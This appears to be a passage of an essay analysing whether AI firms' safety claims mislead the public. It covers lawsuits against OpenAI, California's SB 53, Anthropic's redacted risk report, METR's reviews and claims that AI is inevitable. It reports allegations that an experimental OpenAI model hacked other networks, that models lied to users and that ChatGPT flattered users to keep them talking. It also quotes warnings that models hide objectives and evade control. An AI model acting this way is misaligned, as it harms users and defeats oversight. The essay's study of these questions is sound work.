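OpenAI's lawyers can also argue that some of the statements are puffery rather than checkable factual claims. "Core to our mission" is vague enough to be a good candidate. So is the description of ChatGPT as a team of experts in your pocket, although OpenAI also publishes test results comparing its models with human workers, which can be checked. "Safe by default" is harder to classify. Safety is a matter of degree, but "by default" describes how the company has set up the product, which an expert witness could test. A court is also less likely to excuse a vague assurance when the customer is relying on it to protect a child.

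The Florida act applies only to "trade or commerce", which includes advertising and offering a product, so it doesn't cover most of the reassurance in the wider debate about AI. An investor's letter to the president or a columnist's article may mislead far more people than an advertisement does, but it will seldom be grounds for a consumer protection lawsuit.

### The legal test and the five questions

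The legal test is closest to the first of the five questions, whether a claim is false or misleading, and both cover misleading omissions. Under the law, OpenAI could have deceived parents even if everyone there sincerely believed that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. That belief would clear them of manipulation on Noggle's version of the trickery account, but it might not on Hanna's. The "should have known" standard for penalties is closer to Klenk's view that carelessness about the truth can be enough for manipulation.

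Disclosure is the easiest question for OpenAI, because it made these statements about its own product under its own name. The law of deception is little help in judging pressure, though Florida also brings claims for unfair and unconscionable practices. Those claims are partly about a different kind of manipulation. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter users and imitate affection to keep them talking. The Florida Attorney General's Office cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT answered "yes" about ten times as often as "no". It also quotes OpenAI's admission in April 2025 that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". A chatbot that manipulates its users has a serious defect, but that doesn't show that the company's statements about safety were manipulative.

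An advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. This is the closest legal rule to the question of whether the calm produced by OpenAI's statements was the right emotion, which judges will not consider. Like the fifth question, the rule concerns the evidence the speaker had at the time. A company that called its chatbot safe after a week of hurried testing would struggle to meet either standard, even if the chatbot later turned out to be harmless.

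### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, that many other AI products lack them, and that "no system can be perfect". After the October filings, it told the Associated Press that it intends ChatGPT for people aged 13 and over and requires a parent's permission for anyone under 18 (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The version for teenagers has safeguards meant to reduce their exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit material. OpenAI also sends reminders to take a break and has outside experts review its policies and the model's behaviour.

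The company also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, building skills or productivity, and that they spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. It promised further safeguards and offered to work with the states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

This is a substantial defence. People call cars and medicines safe without meaning that nobody ever comes to harm, and a reasonable parent presumably understands the word that way. ChatGPT has so many users that it could be safe for almost all of them and still produce some terrible conversations. OpenAI also launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) noted that all the allegations in the October suits may date from before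 that launch.

The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous. In October the watchdog Common Sense Media reported that some of the new protections didn't work as intended, and it urged OpenAI to limit the chatbot to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe one. The usage figures are also weak evidence, because an average of 15 minutes a day can include a small number of teenagers who talk to ChatGPT for hours, and the states are most worried about them. "Industry-leading" is a comparison with other chatbots, which may be no safer.

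OpenAI rightly admits that no system can be perfect. The deception claims depend on whether parents could have understood that from the advertisements before anyone sued.

### Where the cases stand

By mid-October Bernard and Hendrix expected courts in nine states to consider many of the same claims in parallel. The cases are in Highlands County, Florida; Maricopa County, Arizona; Faulkner County, Arkansas; Ada County, Idaho; Polk County, Iowa; Shawnee County, Kansas; Lewis and Clark County, Montana; Buffalo County, Nebraska; and Mason County, West Virginia. None of the states has yet won a finding that OpenAI deceived anyone. Florida is also running a criminal investigation connected with a mass shooting at Florida State University. Its attorney general described the investigation as ongoing in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against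 OpenAI*.

More governments have sued OpenAI since June. British Columbia did so in September, and California's attorney general followed in November, accusing the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

Florida wants damages, civil penalties and an order that would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a statement by the privacy group EPIC welcoming the suit, argued that no law has an exemption for AI. The courts may never decide whether OpenAI's statements misled parents, because the case could settle. In August 2026 Meta ended a trial over social media addiction by agreeing to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. A similar deal with OpenAI could still change how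 ChatGPT works.

The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is at an earlier stage. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said that the inquiry could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models. A subpoena is a demand for information, so it is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a complaint, which contains specific allegations.

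### Hacking agents and talk of extinction

These lawsuits are mostly about harm that has already happened to users or people around them. The states write about suicides, shootings, delusions, bad medical advice and children's data. Catastrophe comes up mainly in two places.

The phrase "cyberhacking agents", which appeared in headlines, comes from a single lawsuit, according to Fortune, though the states made the underlying accusation more widely. They say OpenAI created rogue models that hacked into other companies, lied to human users and wrote themselves new instructions. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the incident behind the accusation. In July 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke into several computer networks and spent days hacking Hugging Face, another AI company. Fifteen states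 demanded an explanation in August.

Iowa's October suit includes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Arkansas wants a pause in the testing of advanced models (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). These parts of the suits do concern the loss of human control that people warn about. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing what it calls "misaligned models" and had found nothing close to the July incident.

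Idaho went much further and told the court that the public now faces "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". The Hugging Face hack was serious and is some evidence that OpenAI could lose control of a model, but it falls far short of showing that civilisation might collapse. Idaho's lawsuit about false reassurance appears to contain a fear appeal of its own, so the fifth question applies to the state's lawyers as much as to OpenAI.

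Florida's complaint uses Sam Altman's own warnings about AI against him. In 2015 he said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The same year he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence might wipe people out in pursuit of some other goal. The Florida Attorney General's Office concludes from remarks like these that OpenAI's leaders released ChatGPT even though they believed it could itself cause human extinction.

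Altman's warnings are poor evidence that he knew ChatGPT would harm teenagers. He made them seven years before ChatGPT came out, and he was talking about machines far more capable than any that existed then. Someone can believe that a future system might kill everyone and also believe that the present one is safe to use for homework. The warnings are evidence that he took the long-term danger seriously, or at least said he did.

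Florida's use of executives' public warnings as evidence could still affect how companies talk about risk. If prosecutors treat every warning as proof of guilty knowledge, lawyers will advise executives to give fewer. But a company that keeps quiet about a known danger may also be liable for the omission. The safest course for a company would be to tell customers about the same dangers it describes to researchers and investors.

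The lawsuits may also produce better evidence of whether OpenAI was sincere than outsiders usually get. If the cases go ahead, the states can demand internal emails and test results and question executives under oath. This could show what OpenAI believed about teenagers' safety when it was reassuring their parents. California has a separate rule on candor about catastrophic risk.

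## Company statements about catastrophic risk

The states suing OpenAI rely on general consumer law. California also has a law written for AI developers, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. One clause bars the companies that build the most powerful models from misleading people about catastrophic risk. The clause also covers statements made outside advertising, so it could apply to an interview or a post on X.

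### What the clause forbids

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* prohibits frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead anyone about whether they are following it.

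The act (California, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill lists incidents that count, including a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage. A single teenager's suicide doesn't meet the definition either, so the clause would be of little help to the families in the OpenAI cases.

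A developer has a defence if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who makes a claim he believes but has never checked would not be manipulating anyone on Noggle's version of the trickery account, but he could still break this law.

The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. Only California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November over its safety claims, can go to court to collect it. The penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so smaller ones must obey the clause but face no fine under that section. A million dollars is very little to a company that can raise $30 billion at once, and a public finding that it had misled people about a catastrophe would probably hurt it more.

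### Exaggerated warnings, and speakers outside the law

As worded, the clause covers false alarms as well as false reassurance. If a developer announced that its new model could kill millions when its own tests indicated otherwise, it would be making a false statement about catastrophic risk. In principle, then, the law covers the conduct that Stoller and Strom allege, in which executives manufacture a panic to get the rules they want.

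In practice, a prosecutor would have trouble using the clause because it covers a developer's statements about "its frontier models", while much of the most alarming talk is about AI in general or models that nobody has built yet. In September, Amodei warned that within a year, and perhaps within six months, AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to seize the whole internet, as Ortutay (2026) recalls in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Because this is a forecast about a technology, a lawyer could argue that it isn't a statement about any Anthropic model. The same argument would protect an executive who promised that superhuman AI would turn out fine.

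Campaigners, investors, columnists and officials don't train frontier models, so the clause doesn't bind them. Andreessen Horowitz could repeat its claim about the black box problem without violating the clause. An employee who gives a personal estimate, as Hubinger did, is probably not speaking for his employer, so the clause probably doesn't cover the estimate either.

There is a decent reason to draw the line at developers. They have test results that nobody else can see, so the public can't correct them as it can correct a columnist. A law that fined newspaper writers for misjudging AI would also conflict directly with the First Amendment. Still, a company could pay a penalty for a reassuring claim that its own investors were free to repeat.

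### Whether the law rewards silence

A company can't make a misleading statement about a subject it never mentions, so its lawyers may decide that it is safest to say nothing about catastrophic risk. If they do, the law would discourage warnings as well as false reassurance. The effect could be worst when an employee wants to say something true that most experts reject, because an unpopular claim is harder to defend as reasonable.

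The same section of the code also requires large developers to disclose information about catastrophic risk. They must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a model could be catastrophic, what they do about it, and how they handle risks from models they use only internally. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. A company that left a bad result out of one of these summaries could be violating the clause.

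Companies may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This is better than the silent omission in Breakey's example, where Bob did not know that Anna was holding anything back, because readers who know that something was removed can at least be suspicious.

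The reply works much better for formal reports than for ordinary speech. Few parents or voters will read a safety framework, and the law doesn't require an executive to discuss extinction in an interview.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, a 186-page document on the dangers of its own models, covering February to July. One part deals with automated research. If AI helps researchers build better AI, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared safeguards against them. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from this as low.

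Anthropic wrote in the published version that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

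METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, received the private version and calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR suggested that it would have been more informative to call the figure roughly two than less than two. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. The public wording tended to make the speed-up seem further below two than it was, whether or not anyone intended this.

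In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is meant to alert people before the danger becomes serious. Its complaint was about how close Anthropic had come to that threshold, which matters to anyone deciding how soon to act.

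The same day, METR published a broader study of Anthropic. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks interviewing researchers and looking at internal training data and test scores for unreleased models, though they did not try the models. Most of them concluded that by October the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They thought AI was probably responsible for about 80 per cent of the increase, which they called a subjective estimate.

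These numbers reflect better on Anthropic than the headlines did. If the company was moving twice as fast and AI accounted for four-fifths of the gain, AI alone had made it about 1.8 times as fast. That was in October, with newer models than the ones in the August report, so the August sentence may well have been literally true.

#### What Anthropic removed

Readers can't check much of this for themselves. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions freely and point out where a redaction mattered, but it couldn't show the redacted evidence.

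The evidence that remains is rather weak on its own. The main part is an index that combines many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the tasks were, this figure ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR thought most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The case for "about twice" therefore depends heavily on material the public can't see. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

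In an earlier review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut anything in it, but it cut nothing. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, whereas METR's later team saw far more of the evidence but could publish much less of it.

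Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is plausible, because publishing a document that explains how to build AI faster may well help others do so, and people who worry about catastrophe should not want that. The reason is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same secrets are worth money, and outsiders can't tell which concern decided any particular cut. The writer Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed the idea in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Legislators could then read the evidence without giving it to competitors.

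#### How Anthropic responded

Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa, citing an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

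Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than METR's review of the August report. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, she wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

The August sentence was probably true, and the private version suggests that the people who wrote it believed it. Anthropic spoke under its own name and gave an estimate rather than applying pressure. The sentence may still have been manipulative, because it left out that the company found it plausible it was already past two. A reader who knew this would have taken less comfort from "not yet", so the sentence does badly on Breakey's sunlight test. However, the discrepancy came out because Anthropic had given the private version to an outside critic, which companies that mean to deceive people don't usually do.

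It would also be a weak case under SB 53. Anthropic could cite its central estimate of below two as evidence of good faith, and METR's agreement that the risk was low as evidence that the error, if there was one, was not material. A prosecutor would have a better chance under the rule about safety frameworks if they could show that the company had crossed one of its own thresholds and denied it, but METR found only that this was plausible.

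### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. Ortutay counted 93 pages of "risk factors" in the 335-page document, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's. The section is about 69,800 words long, more than four times as long as Meta's, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

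Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. It told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its safety research, so a misaligned model (one with aims its makers didn't intend) could undermine that work. It also said that a disaster might be too big for the whole insurance industry to cover. Many of these details come from *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

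Set beside the August risk report, the filing sounds far more worried:

| Subject | Risk report, August | Securities filing, October |
|---|---|---|
| Models acting against their makers' wishes | Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely" | Models could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |
| Testing whether models are safe | Models may recognise tests more often than the company believes | Models have become better at hiding their objectives, so the ability to measure alignment "may decline" |
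| Speed of progress | Research is faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place |

The statements in each pair are compatible. The risk report covers models that existed in July, while the filing covers anything that might hurt the business later. The report also commits Anthropic to an estimate, whereas a claim that something "could" happen is almost impossible to disprove.

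The law explains part of the difference. A company that sells shares using a prospectus can owe investors money if the document misstates or omits something material, even if nobody meant to deceive them. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they can show that they investigated the facts properly. A warning is easy to include and may save the company billions later, because it can tell angry shareholders that it warned them. A company writing a blog post usually has the opposite incentive, because it wants customers and regulators to think well of it and an alarming paragraph could put them off.

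Before the filing appeared, The State of AI pointed out that if Anthropic played down the danger, Hubinger, its head of alignment science, would be on record contradicting it.

Liability makes documents franker only up to a point. Lawyers list every risk they can think of, and this prospectus covers the loss of key staff and Amodei's reputation as well as the end of humanity. The length of the list is little evidence of how likely any item is. The State of AI also noted that the rules on risk factors assume that the worst outcome is financial loss for investors, rather than mass loss of life.

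A risk factor can also mislead people by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. American courts have allowed investors to sue over this. The line about models developing too quickly therefore deserves a careful reading, because Anthropic's research was already speeding up when the company filed.

Anthropic is an odd company to use for this comparison, because its public language is hardly soothing. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. The prospectus itself contains a sharper contrast. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders describe a "deeply values-driven organization", started in large part to help the world avoid AI's dangers. Elsewhere the company was more candid about money. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), a Straits Times article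 on the plans from a month earlier, reported that the company admitted the returns on safety spending were unclear and emphasised releasing models continually to stay competitive. Both investors and people relying on the company's promises would want to know about that competitive pressure.

### How to check a hedged phrase

"Low risk" can be an honest summary and still leave a false impression. In August Anthropic moved its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post written for security specialists. Someone who saw only the new rating would find it reassuring and wouldn't know that the danger had grown. The blogger adds that Anthropic raised an earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap in its misuse filters that it had missed for eleven months. The earlier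 rating looks like an honest error, and the company corrected it publicly.

It helps to first compare a rating with the previous one and check whether the company changed the scale in between. The contents page of the August report lists an "updated threshold" for automated AI research among the changes since February. The new threshold may be better, but a "low" in August may not mean the same thing as a "low" in February. It also helps to check the date a rating applies to, since a rating of the July models doesn't cover a model the company finished in September.

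A company can also rate a risk correctly on poor evidence. In its February report, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophe from automated research at "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR (2026) reviewed that claim and agreed with the conclusion but not the argument. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. A fact-checker who asked only whether the risk was very low would have missed these problems, so it helps to find an outside review and read its assessment of the evidence as well as its conclusion.

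Such reviews depend on companies being willing to publish embarrassing information. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was grateful that the company had disclosed a lot of alarming information it didn't have to, and thought better of the company overall, provided that it was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers can't check that condition from the published text, but an evaluator with access to the private version can, at least in part.

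OpenAI describes its protections for teenagers as "industry-leading", which only ranks the company against its rivals. To test this claim, a reader needs to know which competitors OpenAI compared itself with, on what measure and when. The reader also needs to know how often the safeguards fail. If OpenAI gives no failure rate, the phrase deserves about as much trust as puffery.

Another useful test of a statement is how bad things could get before the company would have to change its wording. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would have been equally true whether the factor was 1.2 or 1.97. "Industry-leading" would stay true even if every company's safeguards got worse at the same rate.

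## The claim that AI cannot be stopped

In 2023 and 2024 a US Senate subcommittee held six hearings on how to oversee AI. Some witnesses claimed that AI development would go ahead whatever anyone decided. This differs from the claims in company risk reports, which describe how large a danger is or how well a firm is handling it. A claim of inevitability lowers the demand for action more than it lowers fear. A voter who finds AI terrifying may still not support a law if she thinks no law could make a difference.

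### The Senate hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied all six hearings, in which 21 people gave about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, marked passages of one to six lines, and grouped these into themes. Industry witnesses, and then senators, kept returning to three ideas: AI will bring enormous benefits, AI is inevitable, and American companies uphold American values by building it.

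Leach writes that industry witnesses "frequently" suggested AI was unavoidable, but doesn't count the passages or the speakers. Leach quotes only two of them on this theme and concedes that one, Sam Altman, never said it outright. Altman told the senators that OpenAI could either give people time "to come to grips with this technology" or build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once. Leach fairly objects that Altman left out the option of not building it, but an omitted option is much weaker evidence than a stated claim. Leach also counts ten of sixteen participants as industry, which doesn't match the study's own total of 21. The study is good evidence that senators heard the claim, but it doesn't reliably show how often they heard it.

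The clearest example came from Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI companies use to train their models. Dally (2023), in *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA*, told the September 2023 hearing that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Leach quotes Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor, and argues that senators adopted the industry's way of thinking. But Booker spoke at the first hearing, months before Dally, so he can't have got the phrase from Dally's testimony.

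Leach's main example of how the claim can affect a legislator is Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee. At a hearing in July 2023, he mentioned the experts who wanted to pause AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen". He compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Two of the three witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Leach concludes that Blumenthal's belief that AI was inevitable made him unwilling to consider slowing it down or limiting the companies' power.

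The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), supports only part of this. Blumenthal called AI "an inexorable flow of development", but in the same opening statement he proposed licences for companies doing high-risk work, testing by independent bodies, and a new agency with real enforcement power. Later he asked about "safety brakes" for shutting down a dangerous system. He saw the lawlessness of the gold rush as a reason to regulate, and wanted "a cop on the AI beat". At the last hearing, in 2024, he said that testimony had assured him "the horse was not out of the barn", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. He cited the gold rush again as a reason for Congress to hurry.

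Blumenthal's belief that AI cannot be stopped seems to have led him to rule out a pause, though he remained interested in regulation. He gave a pause very little thought. He offered no evidence that it was impossible, and he soon moved on to asking which countries were closest to America in AI.

### Essays by AI executives

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) looked for the same idea in what company leaders write. He listed 19 people with great power over AI, mostly chief executives and investors, and collected 32 texts. From these he chose two texts, published between 2017 and 2025, by each of the seven people who had written most on the subject. He labelled individual sentences, for example as promising a utopia or dismissing a concern, and gave each text a score. The score is the number of sentences per 1,000 words that express or defend great faith in technology,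 minus the number that challenge it, with the most central ideas counting double.

In ten of the 14 texts, Pérez-Urbina found both a promise of a near-utopian future and a description of technology as the driver of progress. He counted any sentence that treated technology as the "essential, primary, or inevitable" engine of progress, so a text could qualify without claiming that nobody could stop AI. Marc Andreessen's two texts were almost entirely one-sided, while Mustafa Suleyman, who led Microsoft's AI division, wrote about "maintaining societal control of AI". Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text, but Pérez-Urbina warns that such a difference may reflect the audience rather than a change of mind.

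Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, read only two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, and did no quantitative analysis. He found four rhetorical habits in both, including presenting human-level AI as the next stage of history. Altman, for example, lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age before his "Intelligence Age", and sums up decades of research and investment in the words "deep learning worked". Barkett thinks this hides the choices that particular companies made. His evidence from Amodei is weaker, because the passage he cites, about where humanity "was already headed", is about democracy and the rule of law, and Amodei stopped short of calling even those inevitable.

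Close reading can show which futures a writer leaves out, and that the heads of rival companies write alike. It can't show that Altman meant to discourage anyone, and Barkett says that what he found in Amodei's essay is "not evidence of bad faith". Close reading also can't show how the essays affected their readers, and both researchers decline to make claims about that.

Neither study has a comparison group, such as essays by car makers or by critics of AI, so it is hard to tell whether this way of writing is peculiar to AI executives. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared one text each by Andreessen, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of human extinction, and by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI's harms to marginalised people. They concluded that all three treat the future as largely fixed unless people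 adopt the author's own remedy. This may be because people on every side write this way, or because researchers who look for the pattern find it easily.

### Three claims that sound like one

"AI can't be stopped" can mean at least three things:

1. AI development will probably continue.
2. No one could stop it.
3. There is no point in trying.

The forecast that AI development will probably continue is easy to defend, since investors and many governments want it to. But people often keep doing things they could stop. A man who has smoked for thirty years will probably smoke tomorrow, even if he is able to quit. When Blumenthal said a pause wasn't going to happen, he was partly predicting what he and his colleagues would do, because Congress is one of the few bodies that could order one.

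Some people who talk as if technology were unstoppable don't act as if they believe it. In his 2023 manifesto, Andreessen calls the precautionary principle "our enemy", but he would have little reason to oppose caution if it couldn't slow technology down. Leach noticed a similar tension in the Senate, where industry representatives described AI as inevitable but also as fragile enough for strict rules to hold it back. They could consistently reply that strict rules would hurt AI in America while other countries carried on, but then they would only be claiming that one country can't stop AI alone.

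Even if nobody could stop AI, it wouldn't follow that trying was pointless. Ancient philosophers discussed a version of this mistake, which they called the idle argument: there is no point in calling a doctor when you are ill, because if you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call one, and if you are fated to die, the doctor can't help. The Stoic Chrysippus replied that you may be fated to recover because you call the doctor. Similarly, a forecast about AI already includes guesses about what people will do, so it can't be a good reason for them not to do those things.

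People can also try to reduce the risk from AI without stopping it. Bengio told the July 2023 hearing that the right regulation might make a rogue AI less likely "by maybe a factor of 100", though it wouldn't bring the risk to zero. This was his own rough calculation, but a much smaller reduction would still matter. If a law cut the chance of a disaster from 5 per cent to 4, it would most likely make no difference to whether the disaster happened, but on average it would save 10,000 lives for every million at stake.

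A campaign with practically no chance of success can be pointless, because it uses up money and goodwill that might do more good elsewhere. But someone who argues this has to estimate the chance and compare the campaign with the alternatives, and people who just say "inevitable" skip the estimate.

Predicting that AI cannot be stopped can also help to make it true. Two companies might each prefer to pause if the other did too, but both will carry on if each expects the other to. A speaker who persuades them that nobody will pause therefore helps to bring that about, even if he believes what he says. Barkett draws on research into how promises about a technology attract the investment and talent that make it more likely to succeed. Similarly, legislators may not draft a bill because each expects the others to vote against it. A prediction can have this effect only where the outcome depends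 on what people expect.

### The strongest case for the claim

The best version of the argument rests on competition, how easily models can be copied, and how many people can develop AI. Dally made part of this argument to the senators, according to PYMNTS's *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI*. He said that people can put a model on a USB drive and train one in a data centre anywhere in the world, and that no nation or company controls a chokepoint in the supply chain where it could cut off AI development.

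Competition makes stopping even harder. A company that stops alone may lose customers and staff to rivals without making the world any safer, and governments have the same worry about China. Some people who want strict rules also accept part of the argument. Once a dangerous model is open source, nobody can recall all the copies, and Bengio told the July hearing that bad actors then need neither great expertise nor huge amounts of computing power to take advantage of it.

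A careful person could conclude from this that a permanent worldwide halt is very unlikely, because it would take an agreement among many countries and a way to catch cheats. This is an honest argument because other people can check its reasons.

But copying a model is much easier than building a better one. Models that anyone can download can't be recalled, but training a new one may take an enormous number of specialised chips, so it could still be prevented. Eight days before Dally testified, *U.S. should use Nvidia's powerful chips as a 'chokepoint'* (Gordon, 2023) reported that Suleyman wanted America to use Nvidia's chips to force the adoption of AI rules. Amodei had told the Senate Judiciary Committee in July that hardware had many more bottlenecks than software, and that a very large fraction of the chips passed through Taiwan. Russell said that bad actors would need tens or hundreds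 of billions of dollars to develop their own hardware.

The chokepoint in the chip supply may not last, because better methods let developers get the same results from fewer chips and other countries are learning to make their own. If it disappears, AI will be harder to stop later than it is now, but that isn't a reason not to try now.

Dally's employer stood to lose sales if the government used its chips to control AI, but he testified openly as an Nvidia executive. He also accepted that governments could regulate how people deploy and use AI, so he wasn't telling them to give up altogether. On the trickery account, his claim was manipulative only if he thought it was false or thought the resignation it encouraged was misplaced, and nothing in his testimony suggests that he did. His claim is weakest on whether resignation fits the evidence. The ease of copying AI models is a reason to feel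 resigned about those that already exist, but he applied it to AI development in general.

### Do people accept what they think is certain?

Critics of inevitability claims often assume that such claims make people give up. Psychologists have some evidence that this can happen, although much of it is about traffic laws.

In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) tried to explain why earlier studies conflicted. Some had found that people talk themselves into liking what they expect to get. In one, run before the 2000 American election, Kay and two other psychologists found that Democrats and Republicans rated either candidate's victory as more desirable when they had read that it was more likely. Other studies had found that people resent a new restriction and want the forbidden thing more. Laurin and her colleagues suspected that the reaction depends on whether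 the restriction is certain.

They first asked 76 undergraduates about lower speed limits in cities. All the students read that experts thought lower limits would improve safety, and one group read nothing else. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that this would definitely happen. The rest read that it would happen if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students told the change was certain liked it more (a standardised effect of 0.26), and those told it was only likely liked it less (an effect of 0.18, just short of statistical significance). Both effects were about 0.4 among frequent drivers, and neither appeared among students who seldom drove.

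The second experiment tested how 258 American adults reacted to a ban on using a phone while driving. Half read about a ban in the United States and half about one in India, which wouldn't affect them. People who thought a ban at home was certain said using a phone while driving mattered less to them. People who thought it was only likely said it mattered more, even when they had read that there was just a small chance that officials would reject it. Reading about India produced neither effect, which suggests that people weren't simply taking the certainty of a ban as a sign that it was a good idea. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They’re Stuck With*, Laurin explains that if she can't do anything about a restriction, "I'm better off if I just give up".

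These studies are small. The second experiment split its participants into eight groups of only about 32 people each. It repeated the main finding with new materials, but the same team ran both experiments. The finding is also a little hard to reconcile with the election study, since nobody could be certain who would win. In 2018 Laurin published three field studies with a related result. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favorably just after it took effect than just before, and she found the same pattern with a smoking ban in Ontario and with Americans' views of Donald Trump's presidency. People seem to accept something most readily once it has happened, so a prediction alone may have less effect.

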